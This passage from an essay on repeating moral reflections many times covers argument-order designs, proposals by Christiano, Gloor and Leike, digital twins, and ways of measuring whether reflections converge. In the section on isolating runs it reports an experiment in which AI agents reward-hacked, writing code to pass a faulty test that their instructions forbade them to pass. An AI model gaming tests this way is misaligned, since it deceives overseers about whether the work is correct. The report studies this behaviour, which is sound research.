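Each argument still appears once in each position. It also comes directly after every other argument exactly once, and any two arguments appear in each order in half the runs. The same pattern works for ten arguments. The first run takes them in the order 1, 2, 10, 3, 9, 4, 8, 5, 7, 6, and each later run adds one to every number, with 10 going back to 1. The ten runs then contain each of the 90 possible ordered pairs of neighbours once. Odd numbers of arguments usually need twice as many runs. For a hundred runs, the designer can make ten such squares and randomly assign the numbers to the arguments each time. This keeps the balance and adds many more orders.

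This handles positions and pairs, but not longer sequences. Anna might give up her view of family only if she hears about evolution, then impartiality, then a particular famine. With random numbering, about a sixth of the runs will have any three arguments in a given order, so a hundred runs would probably reveal this effect. An effect that needs six arguments in one order would occur in about one run in 720, so a hundred runs would most likely miss it.

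Some orders also make no sense, because a reply has to come after the argument it answers. If the ten items are five arguments and five replies, only 113,400 orders meet this condition. Keeping each reply directly after its argument leaves five pairs and 120 orders, which are far easier to sample. But then readers have no time to consider an argument before they see the reply, and some might reach a different conclusion if they did.

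### Designs for the thinking

The oldest detailed design, from Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), needs only one run. Christiano tried to give an AI a precisely defined goal without writing down any values. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for specifying a process for finding good values and telling the AI to go by its result. Christiano's process starts with an emulation, a program that reproduces one particular human's thinking. The emulated person enters a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and the values they eventually decide on become the AI's goal. Nobody has to run the program, but the AI would have to work out, as well as it could, what the program would produce if it ran for an extremely long time.

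Part of the attraction was that people facing an urgent danger could leave the philosophy to someone with more time. Christiano thought the result was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. Because the goal was precise, critics could make specific objections to it. One was that such strange surroundings might twist the emulated person in unpredictable ways. Christiano later doubted whether an AI could reason usefully about such an abstract definition.

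Since a program defines the process, somebody could start it again with a different person or a different first question. Christiano instead relied on running the deliberation long enough that one could expect it to have converged. But two emulated people who started differently may have reached different conclusions even if both have stopped changing their minds after a million years, and neither would know. If an AI only estimates the results, it would use the same methods for all hundred runs, and a bias in those methods could look like agreement.

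Gloor's design includes parallel runs. The person reflecting lives somewhere pleasant with an AI adviser that has knowledge of the schools of philosophy. They can ask for experiments with copies of themselves. One experiment might show what they would value if they had first met effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) in San Francisco rather than Oxford. In another, a copy might read the moral philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer only after reading LessWrong. Copies can also grow up with a different gender, ethnicity or family income. Afterward, the copies write up their insights, and the original person either uses these to decide or lets a trusted copy decide.

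Gloor gives no scheme for choosing which orders to try, so the person in charge could run the experiments that interest them and stop when satisfied. A balanced set of orders would fix that. The last step is harder to fix because one person reads all the reports, in some order, and then decides, so the process still ends in a single reflection with the usual weaknesses. A cautious designer might have several copies read the same reports in different orders before anyone decides. Gloor also mentions more exotic dangers. Someone who asks for a simulation to learn about kinds of pleasure might spend centuries in it and forget their ideals, and an attacker might try to influence the outcome if they expect others to act on it.

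Neither design is possible today, but Gloor has also suggested that researchers hold moral reflection retreats, which could be done now without copies. They would state their hypotheses in advance, survey the participants in detail beforehand, and study how people form convictions. Then they would hold another retreat and check whether people who gave similar survey answers also finished with similar views. This would show whether starting points predict endpoints, at least among people who enjoy such retreats. Randomly assigning the reading order would let the organisers test for order effects with little extra effort. Twenty people who eat together and argue every evening are closer to one run than to twenty, so ten small retreats would be more informative than one large one.

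*A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023) describes a way to do something similar with language models. Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, started from the premise that AI companies mostly decide by themselves how their chatbots should answer contested moral questions. He based his proposal on the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, debate it and decide. A reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody can hold one for each of millions of questions.

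His alternative has four steps. First, developers collect questions whose answers depend on values. Next, they hire people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record the deliberations. Each participant also writes a page or two about whatever might have shaped their opinions, such as their upbringing, politics and formative experiences. The developers then train a language model to imitate each participant's contributions, given that person's description. Finally, to answer a new question, they have many copies of the model deliberate, each with a different background, and combine the results.

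Leike wanted developers to rerun the deliberation with other simulated participants and see how much the decision changed, which is the central idea of parallel reflection on a small scale. He also saw the problem of path dependence. People who know nothing about a topic may not know what to ask, and he wondered how to help them start without pushing them onto one track that determines their decision. But his simulated citizens represent the values people have now. He connected the proposal to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition and said a full version would need simulated people whose views develop over time. In his version, developers wait for real people to change their minds and then record them again. He considered it an open problem to make the simulated people smarter without changing their values, since education tends to change real people's values.

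### How faithful are simulated people?

Leike thought a simulation could include people no recruiter would ever find. His example is an Asian transgender man, born in Sweden in the 1950s, who likes the novels of Greg Egan. A language model will produce opinions for this man, but they may not resemble what he would think. Leike expected models to do worse on very unusual views.

Researchers have since tested "digital twins", which are language models that answer as a specific person would, based on that person's earlier answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues, whose twins drew on interviews and surveys. These twins matched participants' answers to a large American social survey 86% as consistently as the participants matched their own. With Twin-2K-500, a dataset of more than 500 answers per person, twins were right 71.7% of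 the time, or about 88% of the human benchmark, but they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

People don't always give the same answers twice, so it seems fair not to expect a twin to predict Anna's answers better than she does. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that researchers set the benchmark by asking participants the same questions again two weeks later, then divide the twin's accuracy by the participant's own. An accuracy of 71.7% at 88% of the benchmark implies that participants repeated their own answers about 82% of the time.

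But much of this accuracy may come from knowing what people in general are like. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), researchers gave some twins a person's full record and others only demographic facts such as age and sex. Accuracy was 0.748 with the full record, 0.746 with only demographic facts, and 0.629 for random answers. The difference between the first two is well within chance. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes a similar pattern in personality tests. Most models stayed close to the population average or to their own default expectations, so a low average error did not show that they had captured anyone in particular. GPT-4, now an old model, came closest to being an exception.

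This fault is worse for comparing runs than for predicting a survey, because the runs are supposed to reveal disagreement, and a simulator that draws everyone towards the average removes it. It also gives all the runs a common source of error. Suppose 70 people out of 100 would leave the money to strangers. A model that gives the majority's answer for everyone is right 70% of the time, but it turns a 70 to 30 split into unanimity. Using a newer chatbot may not help. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that a benchmark called Psych-201 showed that the later stages of training, which turn a raw model into a helpful assistant, make its behaviour less like that of humans. On the same benchmark, telling an ordinary chat model to play a given person did not improve its predictions about individuals.

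Reflection is also harder to simulate than answers to a questionnaire, because the simulated person has to change their mind when the real one would. Leike listed this among the technical difficulties. Errors could also add up. If a simulated Anna reacts to each argument as the real Anna would 88% of the time, and the errors are independent, she reacts correctly to all ten arguments in only 28% of runs. Her endpoint could still be accurate, since some errors will cancel out, but nobody has measured how often they do.

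The natural check, which Leike recommended, is to hold some of the deliberations with real people and compare the outcomes. A designer with a thousand simulated runs could ask thirty of the real people to go through the same arguments in the same order as one of their simulated selves. Until simulations pass such tests, they are probably best used for planning. Organisers can use them to identify which orders and framings are likely to matter, then spend scarce human time on those.

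### Isolation and exchange

Runs that have no contact lose a valuable chance to correct each other's mistakes, as people do when they argue. For example, the book on suffering might say that a certain sum will save ten lives when it will really save one, and only one of Anna's eight copies might look it up. The other seven would go on believing the book, but if the copies could talk, they would all know about the mistake within a minute.

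But people who talk to each other also copy each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that philosophy students copy their teachers' verdicts. If simulated reflectors adopt each other's conclusions as easily, a hundred of them in conversation might provide little more evidence than the first few to speak.

Keeping the runs apart has its own weakness, as an experiment with AI agents shows. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the test. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted and whether it had passed. In the first round,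 33% of them cheated, although the record was still empty and they could not have been copying their teammates.

Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Simulated reflectors could be just as sensitive to a stray sentence, although breaking a rule in a programming task is not a moral conclusion. Isolated runs that share the same instructions are therefore not independent, and designers should vary the wording of the instructions just as they vary the arguments.

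A sensible compromise is to isolate the runs first, let the copies talk afterwards, and record every endpoint at both stages. Six of Anna's eight runs favoured strangers and two favoured her sister. If the eight copies then meet and all favour strangers, someone who sees only the final result will think that eight reflections agreed independently. Someone with both records knows that six agreed and two changed their minds afterwards, and can ask the two why. They may have learned that they had misread a passage, which anyone can check, or they may have felt outnumbered. It would help if the copies exchanged arguments before verdicts, so that at first nobody knows which side has the majority.

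With more runs, the organisers can keep some independence in the second stage too. Sixteen copies could meet in four groups of four, with no contact between the groups. If all four groups reach the same answer for the same reason, their agreement is much better evidence than agreement in one meeting of sixteen, where a single eloquent copy could persuade everybody. A few more copies could stay isolated throughout, to check whether the others changed their minds only because they had more time to think. Leike points out that designers could also make simulated participants more willing to compromise than the people they represent. That might produce more agreement in the second stage, but the agreement would be weaker evidence of what the real people would accept.

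### Time, money and the people inside the runs

Human time is likely to be a bigger obstacle than money, especially if each run lasts for years. A hundred people who each reflect for ten years use a thousand person-years, which can't be recovered if the design turns out to be flawed. At a few hundred thousand dollars each, a hundred real mini-publics would cost tens of millions, which a government could afford for a decision that shapes centuries. Simulation is far cheaper. Leike estimated in 2023 that, with a model that is now very old, a dollar bought a deliberation that would take people tens of hours.

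AI could save some of this time, though perhaps not the part that matters most. Torges (2026) notes in *How long is the long reflection?*, published in Forethought's newsletter, that people who once imagined a reflection of 10,000 years now take seriously one of weeks or months, because they expect AI to do the thinking faster. Torges thinks this confuses learning with becoming. Learning means coming to more accurate beliefs, and AI can speed it up enormously by producing evidence and arguments in parallel. Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides, which Torges argues takes experience and practice on the timescale of a human life.

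One of his examples is a man who wants revenge. An AI runs a vast number of simulations of him and reports that if he became a more whole person, he would see that his desire for revenge does him no good. The man now knows this and still wants revenge, because only becoming more whole would change what he wants. Predicting what he will actually choose doesn't help either. He hears the prediction before he chooses, so it can be accurate only if it matches what he would have done anyway or if hearing it makes him do it.

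*For A Deep Reflection* is more optimistic, and suggests that a few years with AI assistance might achieve more than humans could in a thousand. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Simulated runs can show Anna in an afternoon that her will depends on her reading order, which she would never have learned just by living. Deciding what to do about it may still take her years. Torges's limit also applies mainly to people who stay as they are. An emulated Anna who lives through forty years of reflection in a week has had the experience and the practice, and if the real Anna trusts her enough to hand over the decision, as Gloor's design allows, very little calendar time has to pass. Torges would reply that the real Anna still has to choose whether to hand it over, and to which emulated Anna.

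An emulation that can go through forty years of change may well be a person, with her own interest in how the run goes and what happens when it ends. A thousand such runs would add up to 40,000 years of life, and nobody knows how to tell whether anyone would be experiencing it. Cruder simulations are less likely to matter morally, but also less likely to be right about Anna. As the LessWrong commenter on the long reflection feared, this tradeoff may be unavoidable.

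The most informative starting points could be the worst to live through. A faithful run that starts from the life of an enslaved woman from Thrace requires someone who has been a slave, or who remembers it as though she had. Gloor's milder experiment of growing up in a poorer family still requires somebody to grow up poor. He also warns that copies may not want to cooperate. Anna can agree to the experiment in advance, and her copies will remember agreeing, but a copy who learns that she is number 412 and that her world ends when she hands in her report has more at stake than Anna had.

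If copies may refuse, the designer has to record the refusals as carefully as the endpoints. Suppose fifty copies start with the book on suffering and fifty with the book on shared lives, and twenty of the first group find the reading unbearable and leave. Those twenty may have taken the argument more seriously than any other copies did. If every remaining copy sides with the book it read first, the finished runs favour family by 50 to 30, even though equal numbers started with each book.

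## Measuring how far the endpoint depends on the path

After the runs end, someone has to decide which of them reached the same view. Comparing the final reports isn't enough, because people can describe different views in the same words. Act-consequentialists, for example, agree that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome, but they disagree about what makes an outcome better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* counts as act-consequentialists both utilitarians, who judge outcomes by everyone's pleasure and pain, and ethical egoists, who judge them only by what is good for themselves. Two of Anna's runs could both make her a consequentialist, even though she would give her money to strangers after one and spend it on herself after the other.

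People can also describe one view in different words. One run might end in the belief that God wills people to produce as much happiness as possible, and another in utilitarianism without God. The two Annas would agree about which acts are right and disagree only about why. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* discusses a stronger claim, that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act, though Brown argued in 2011 that some theories have no such counterpart. If the claim is even roughly right, the name of a theory is a poor guide to where a run ended. The reasons are still worth recording, because the religious Anna might change her verdicts if she lost her faith.

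### Making the endpoints comparable

The remedy is to give every run the same practical tasks at the end, such as judging a fixed set of cases, ranking options, or dividing resources.

When runs are compared by their verdicts, the distance between two runs is the share of cases on which they differ. This depends heavily on the cases. If nobody disputes 15 cases out of 20, two runs that disagree about all the others still agree 75% of the time. Runs can also agree on familiar cases but differ on unfamiliar ones. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of a language model on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On familiar kinds of examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On an unfamiliar kind, where the correct answer was that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited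 the doctor", scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A list of moral cases should therefore include some that no text on the reading list discusses.

A full ranking gives more information than the top choice alone. If Anna can leave her money to strangers, leave it to her sister or divide it equally, two runs may agree on the best option but not on the second best, which will matter if anyone later holds a vote. One can measure this disagreement by counting the pairs of options that two runs rank in opposite orders, from 0 to 3 when there are three options. But the questionnaire can also create differences. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports that when language models were given the same moral tradeoffs with the options reversed, this alone changed the ranking of principles or made it inconsistent in 26 of 30 sets. It would be sensible to ask each run for its ranking twice,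 with the options reversed the second time.

Percentage shares work well for comparing runs on how to divide an estate or a budget. If one run gives strangers 80% and another gives them 70%, the two differ by 10 percentage points. Shares are less useful for questions such as whether Anna may break a promise.

Ratings in words are riskier, since one person's "a lot" may be another's "some". King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, quote Amartya Sen's observation that people in Kerala, who lived the longest in India, also reported the most illness. To make ratings comparable, they have everyone rate the same imaginary people as well as themselves. Suppose one run rates the weight it gives strangers as "a lot", and gives the same rating to a woman who leaves them 10% of her money. Another rates itself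 as "some", and gives that rating to a woman who leaves them 50%. The second run gives strangers more weight, although it chose the weaker word.

The correction works only if each person uses the words the same way for themselves and for the imaginary people, and if everyone understands the descriptions alike. Moral reflection could easily lead people to understand the descriptions differently. For example, someone who has come to think of a bequest as repayment of a debt may no longer see the woman who leaves 10% as generous at all.

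Any measure of agreement between endpoints needs a rule for questions on which a person has no opinion. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated agents who could accept, reject or leave open each of seven sentences. He called two endpoints compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction, and separately measured how similar they were. An agent who has no opinion about promises is compatible with one who thinks promises are sacred, but they haven't reached the same view. In his simulations, reflection raised the share of compatible pairs from 7% to 31%, while similarity rose only slightly.

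If the reports are free text, a reader can group two reports together when each implies the other. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) describe this test for language models' answers in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. Every run should also report in the same format, because the format can affect the response. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models acted as moral judges when researchers asked for a verdict from a list, but mostly offered support and practical advice when the question was open-ended.

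### An invented example with 100 runs

In this invented example, five people consider how someone in Anna's position should leave her money. Each person goes through the arguments in four different orders and repeats each order five times from the same starting state, which makes 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 runs. Every run ends in view A (leave it to strangers), B (leave it to the sister) or C (divide it equally).

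| Person | A | B | C | Chance that two of this person's runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 18 | 1 | 1 | 81.5% |
| Anna | 15 | 3 | 2 | 59.5% |
| Chloe | 8 | 8 | 4 | 36.0% |
| David | 3 | 12 | 5 | 44.5% |
| Elif | 1 | 11 | 8 | 46.5% |
| All | 45 | 35 | 20 | 53.6% (average) |

To measure agreement, draw one of the 100 runs at random, put it back and draw again. The chance that both ended in A is 0.45 × 0.45, and adding the chances for B and C gives 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.365. Two runs therefore agree 36.5% of the time. If both draws come from the same person, the chance is the average of the five figures in the last column, 53.6%. (A run sometimes gets drawn twice and agrees with itself. Without those cases the figures are 35.9% and 51.2%.)

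Two runs by the same person agree much more often than two runs by different people, so the endpoint depends partly on who is reflecting. But two runs by the same person still disagree 46.4% of the time on average, and that must come from the order, the framing or chance. The rate varies between people. Ben nearly always sides with strangers, whereas Chloe's runs are split almost evenly among the three views, so the chance that two of them agree is close to its minimum of one third. In Gloor's terms, Chloe's values on this question look under-defined, while Ben's mostly don't.

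Agreement rates depend on how finely researchers divide the views. If someone counts dividing the money equally as a way of favouring the sister, and so merges C with B, overall agreement rises from 36.5% to 50.5% even though no run's conclusion has changed. Researchers should therefore settle the groups before the runs end.

Repeats are useful because averaging them reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of the starting point. Statisticians rely on this in Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method in which a program moves step by step through possible answers and where it started should eventually stop mattering. *Nested R̂* (2021) proposes starting a group of these runs, called chains, at one point with different random numbers, then comparing the group's average with those of groups that started elsewhere. Quadrupling the number of chains in each group cuts the variance due to chance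 in its average to a quarter. If the averages remain far apart, the chains still depend on their starting points. In the same way, more repeats would give a more precise picture of Ben and Elif, but they wouldn't shrink the underlying difference between the two. They also wouldn't show how other people differ, because there would still be only five people.

In Freivogel's simulation, too, runs from the same starting point agreed more often than runs from different ones. Of the starting points from which an agent could reach a full equilibrium, 77% each led to only one. When two of these starting points were compared, they led to the same equilibrium in only 27% of pairs. The order of arguments plays no part in his model, so when one starting point led to several endpoints, it was because the program chose randomly between revisions it rated equally good.

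### Separating order from chance

Chloe's totals of 8, 8 and 4 could have arisen in very different ways. Here are two invented breakdowns, each with five repeats of every order:

| Order | Chloe's endpoints if order matters (A/B/C) | Chloe's endpoints if it doesn't (A/B/C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/0/0 | 3/2/0 |
| 2 | 0/5/0 | 1/3/1 |
| 3 | 3/2/0 | 3/1/1 |
| 4 | 0/1/4 | 1/2/2 |

This comparison uses only pairs of different runs, because with just five repeats of each order, pairing a run with itself would badly distort the result. In the middle column, two of Chloe's runs agree 75% of the time if they had the same order and 21% of the time if they had different orders, so her endpoint depends mostly on the order. In the last column the figures are 30% and 33%. Repeating an order there makes Chloe no more likely to repeat her answer, and her endpoint seems to depend on chance. To check that the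 75% isn't luck, one can repeatedly sort the 20 endpoints in the middle column into four random groups of five. Runs in the same group would agree about 33% of the time on average, and almost never 75%.

It is better to make this comparison within each person before pooling the results. An order that moves Ben towards strangers may move David towards the sister, and pooling would then cancel out the two effects. If any other feature varies between repeats, such as the opening question, its effect will look like chance until someone holds it fixed too.

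Repeats can show that even trivial framing matters. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) gave language models a scenario that tempted them into insider trading, and ran every wording 300 times. Llama 3.3 70B broke the rule in 0% of runs with some company names and 88.7% with others. With 300 repeats, chance would rarely shift a rate by more than about six points, so the names must have mattered. Repeating only one wording would not have revealed this. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that 40% of the repeated questions got identical answers every time from the same model, and that averaging over repeats could not remove inconsistencies between different forms of a question. With a limited budget, new orders are usually more useful than further repeats once there are enough repeats to estimate the effect of chance.

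A low order effect doesn't mean that the reflection is good. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a language model on moral arguments that it scored itself. After training, reversing the options changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy on questions about fables, which had clear right answers, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Chloe could likewise become less sensitive to order by becoming more stubborn.

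### Endpoints that nobody has seen yet

A hundred runs can miss a view that people would sometimes reach. If a run has probability *p* of reaching some endpoint, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An endpoint reached 5% of the time therefore takes 59 independent runs to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and one reached 1% of the time takes 299.

Nuclear safety engineers also use 59 runs. They vary the inputs of a computer model and use the most extreme of the 59 results as a cautious bound on what would happen 95% of the time. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) warns that this bound tends to be much too high. Similarly, 59 runs will probably include an endpoint that occurs 5% of the time, but they give only a rough idea of how common it is. A view that appears once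 in 59 runs could easily have a true rate of 1% or 7%.

The runs need to be independent, and repeated runs from the same person may not be. Suppose one person in twenty always reaches view D, and nobody else ever does. A hundred different people with one run each would miss D with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Five people with twenty runs each would miss it with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, and giving each of them a thousand runs wouldn't help.

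The runs can also be used to estimate how likely the next one is to reach a new endpoint. McCabe's team uses a method related to the one ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. The method is to divide the number of endpoints that occurred exactly once by the number of runs. Ben reached B once and C once in 20 runs, so there is roughly a 10% chance that his next run will end somewhere new for him. McCabe and colleagues found that small samples of a language model's answers usually understate their variety, and there is no obvious reason for moral reflections to be different. In the example as a whole, no view occurred only once, so the estimated chance of a new view is zero, which is too low for the reason view D illustrates.

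### What to examine after the counts

Averages can be misleading when endpoints cluster. If A gives strangers 100%, B gives them nothing and C gives them 50%, the average across Chloe's 20 runs is 50%, but only four of those runs ended at C. A decision-maker who saw only the average might think Chloe was a moderate, whereas a plot of every endpoint would show two large groups with a small one between them.

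The runs may also have ended before people's conclusions settled. The online comment *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* raises the possibility that someone's conclusions never settle, but keep moving between several positions as they return to old arguments. Recording each person's leaning throughout the run helps, because one can then compare the third quarter with the last. But people whose views change very slowly look settled over any short stretch, a problem statisticians have often found with single chains. It is safer to pick some runs at random and continue them well past the planned end. If ten are continued and nobody's view changes, up to about a quarter of all the runs might still have shown a change if continued, so ten runs are not enough. Even if every run has settled, they may have settled on different conclusions, as happened in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's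 model.

If there are clusters, the next step is to find which argument separates them. The recorded leanings show where two runs with the same starting person began to diverge. One can also compare runs in which one argument came before another with runs in which it came after. But ten arguments form 45 pairs, and four orders allow at most 16 patterns of "before" and "after". Several pairs must therefore share a pattern, and the results can't separate their effects. Even with many more orders, testing 45 pairs at the usual 5% level would produce about two false alarms. So any suspected pair needs testing in new runs that swap only those two arguments. If swapping the book on suffering with the book on shared lives moves Chloe from A to B, she at least knows which disagreement to think about.

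Clusters may still agree on what to reject, just as Carlsmith's possible selves all reject torturing cats. The organisers can find this out only if the closing questions include options they expect nobody to favour, such as giving the money to whoever sues for it first.

Such agreement isn't guaranteed. Freivogel also started agents from every possible consistent set of opinions on his seven sentences, 2,186 in all, for each of 30 sets of arguments. The agents typically ended in only about 22 different positions, but for every sentence, some agents accepted it and others rejected it. Real people would probably agree more, because they share a good deal from the start and would be reflecting on sentences that have content.

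### Deciding which runs to leave out

Some runs will go wrong. A reader skips half the list, a simulation crashes, or somebody tells Chloe what Ben concluded. Excluding these runs is reasonable, but choosing which to exclude after seeing where they ended can bias the result. Suppose the organiser thinks people divide the money equally when they are tired of thinking, and so drops the 20 runs that ended in C. View A now has 45 of the remaining 80 runs, a majority it didn't have before. Agreement between two random runs rises from 36.5% to 50.8%, and the organiser may sincerely attribute the clearer result to better data.

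A more careful organiser can make the same mistake. Suppose a fifth of the runs behind each view contain a serious factual error: 9 in A, 7 in B and 4 in C. The organiser finds C surprising, reads only those 20 transcripts closely, and removes the four with errors. Every removal is justified, but 16 equally bad runs remain because the organiser didn't find their conclusions surprising enough to check.

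The organisers should therefore write the exclusion rules before the first run and have people who don't know the endpoints apply them. The rules might exclude runs in which the person didn't finish the reading, had contact with another run, or failed a short test of whether they understood the arguments. Freivogel's analysis has a similar rule, which applies whatever the agent believes. He counts an endpoint only if the agent's theory accounts for all its opinions and no other position scores better on his measures of fit, simplicity and faithfulness to the starting opinions. Only 13,621 of 26,000 simulated starting points led to an endpoint that passed this strict rule.

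Even a rule that ignores content can favour one view. A rule against unfinished reading, for example, would remove the copies of Anna who left because they found the book on suffering unbearable. The organisers should publish the last recorded leaning of every excluded run, and the results with and without the exclusions. They will also meet failures that no existing rule covers, such as an adviser that flattered everyone who mentioned their family. They can write a new rule, apply it to all 100 runs, and say that they wrote it late. If the new rule changes which view comes out ahead, it would be wise to rerun the whole set with a different adviser.

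## Experiments that repeated the same process many times

Nobody has tested the whole proposal by putting people through long moral reflections many times and comparing where they ended, but researchers have tested parts of it. Some varied the starting point of a person thinking alone, or which case that person considered first. Others divided thousands of people into separate groups, gave every group the same choices and measured how far the groups diverged. More recently, researchers have run similar experiments on language models, which they can restart as often as they like.

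### Simulated agents that revise their opinions

Freivogel's simulations follow a reflection all the way from initial opinions to a stable endpoint. Each agent has commitments, which are the sentences it accepts or rejects, and a theory, which is a set of principles with consequences. A fixed list of valid arguments determines what follows from what. The agent tries to meet three standards. Account is the fit between the theory's consequences and the agent's commitments. Simplicity, which Freivogel calls systematicity, is higher for a theory with few principles and many consequences. Faithfulness is the closeness of the agent's present commitments to the ones it began with. A single score combines them:

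score = 0.55 × account + 0.35 × simplicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

The agent keeps its commitments fixed while it looks for the theory with the best score, then keeps that theory fixed while it looks for the best commitments, and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

In Freivogel's example, an agent holds three opinions. A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The agent then considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle fits the opinions about the judge and the bridge, but it forbids diverting the trolley.

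The table shows the agent's choices, using simpler measures than Freivogel's. Account is the share of the four sentences (three opinions and the principle) on which the agent and its theory agree. Simplicity is 1 divided by the number of principles, and faithfulness is the share of starting opinions that the agent keeps.

| What the agent does | Account | Simplicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
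| Adopts the principle but still approves of diverting the trolley | 3/4 | 1 | 3/3 | 0.86 |
| Adopts the principle and now rejects diverting the trolley | 4/4 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.97 |
| Rejects the principle and treats its three opinions as three principles | 4/4 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 0.77 |

The agent scores highest by giving up its opinion about diverting the trolley, and Freivogel's agent also gives it up under his own measures. But if the weights were 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75, the third choice would score highest (0.97), and the agent would keep all three opinions. So two people with the same opinions and arguments can reach different conclusions because one of them cares more about having a tidy theory. Freivogel gave all his agents the same weights, which he chose by searching for a combination that often led to a full equilibrium.

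Even with shared weights, agents that started from different opinions usually finished with different opinions. Reflection removed the conflict in 27% of the pairs whose opinions contradicted each other at the start, but it created one in 17% of the few pairs that started without a conflict. In these latter cases, the only theories that covered both agents' opinions were very unwieldy, so each agent chose a neater theory, and the two neater theories contradicted each other.

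Freivogel thinks the demand for simplicity explains much of the agreement he found, since it leaves agents fewer theories to choose from. When he lowered its weight, fewer pairs ended with compatible opinions. This makes the agreement weaker evidence, because he gave every agent the same preference for simple theories, and a philosopher who thinks morality is complicated would probably not have agreed with them.

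Chance played a smaller part than the starting opinions. The program chose randomly between tied revisions, so one starting point sometimes led to several endpoints. In 8 of 30,879 cases, every sentence on the list was accepted at one endpoint and rejected at another. But Freivogel's lists had only seven sentences, with no content. When another philosopher applied the method to one real principle, about taking precautions, the application involved more than a hundred elements. If an agent can accept, reject or leave open each of a hundred sentences, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible positions, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Freivogel expects many more ties at that size, and therefore many more endpoints.

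His agents also have all the arguments from the start, whereas Anna has to read one book before the other. Experiments on people give better evidence about the effects of order.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether people trained in ethics are less sensitive to order than Anna is. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The study used three stories in which someone kills one person to save five from a runaway boxcar. In Switch, the person diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills someone. In Push, they shove a hiker into its path, and in Drop, they pull a lever that drops someone into its path. Each participant read Switch and one of the other two, in random order,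 and rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

| Story | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Ratings of Switch moved by a full point depending on the order of the stories. People who have just condemned pushing a hiker seem to judge the switch more harshly, but those who start with the switch don't become nearly as lenient about pushing. The order therefore changes whether people see a moral difference between the stories. When Switch came first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when it came second.

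The philosophers were about as sensitive to order as everyone else. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two stories equally rose from 26% to 56% when Switch came second. Among the other philosophers it rose from 42% to 52%. The larger shift among ethicists could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to choose ethicists for the runs in the hope of steadier judgments. Neither familiarity with the trolley problem nor a stable prior opinion about it reduced the effect.

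Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and other versions of each story, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first story, against 49 for the others. They were also less likely to rate the two stories equally (39% against 54%), so the extra thought apparently changed some verdicts. But the order of the stories influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. Longer thinking can therefore change the views people end up with without bringing those views closer together.

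Wording had an even larger effect. In one version of a puzzle, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone. Across this puzzle and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% when they described how many would die. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that this difference may be rational, because people may take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second puzzle people read, but answers to that puzzle shifted towards those encouraged by the first puzzle's wording. They leave open that the answers could be rational for some other reason.

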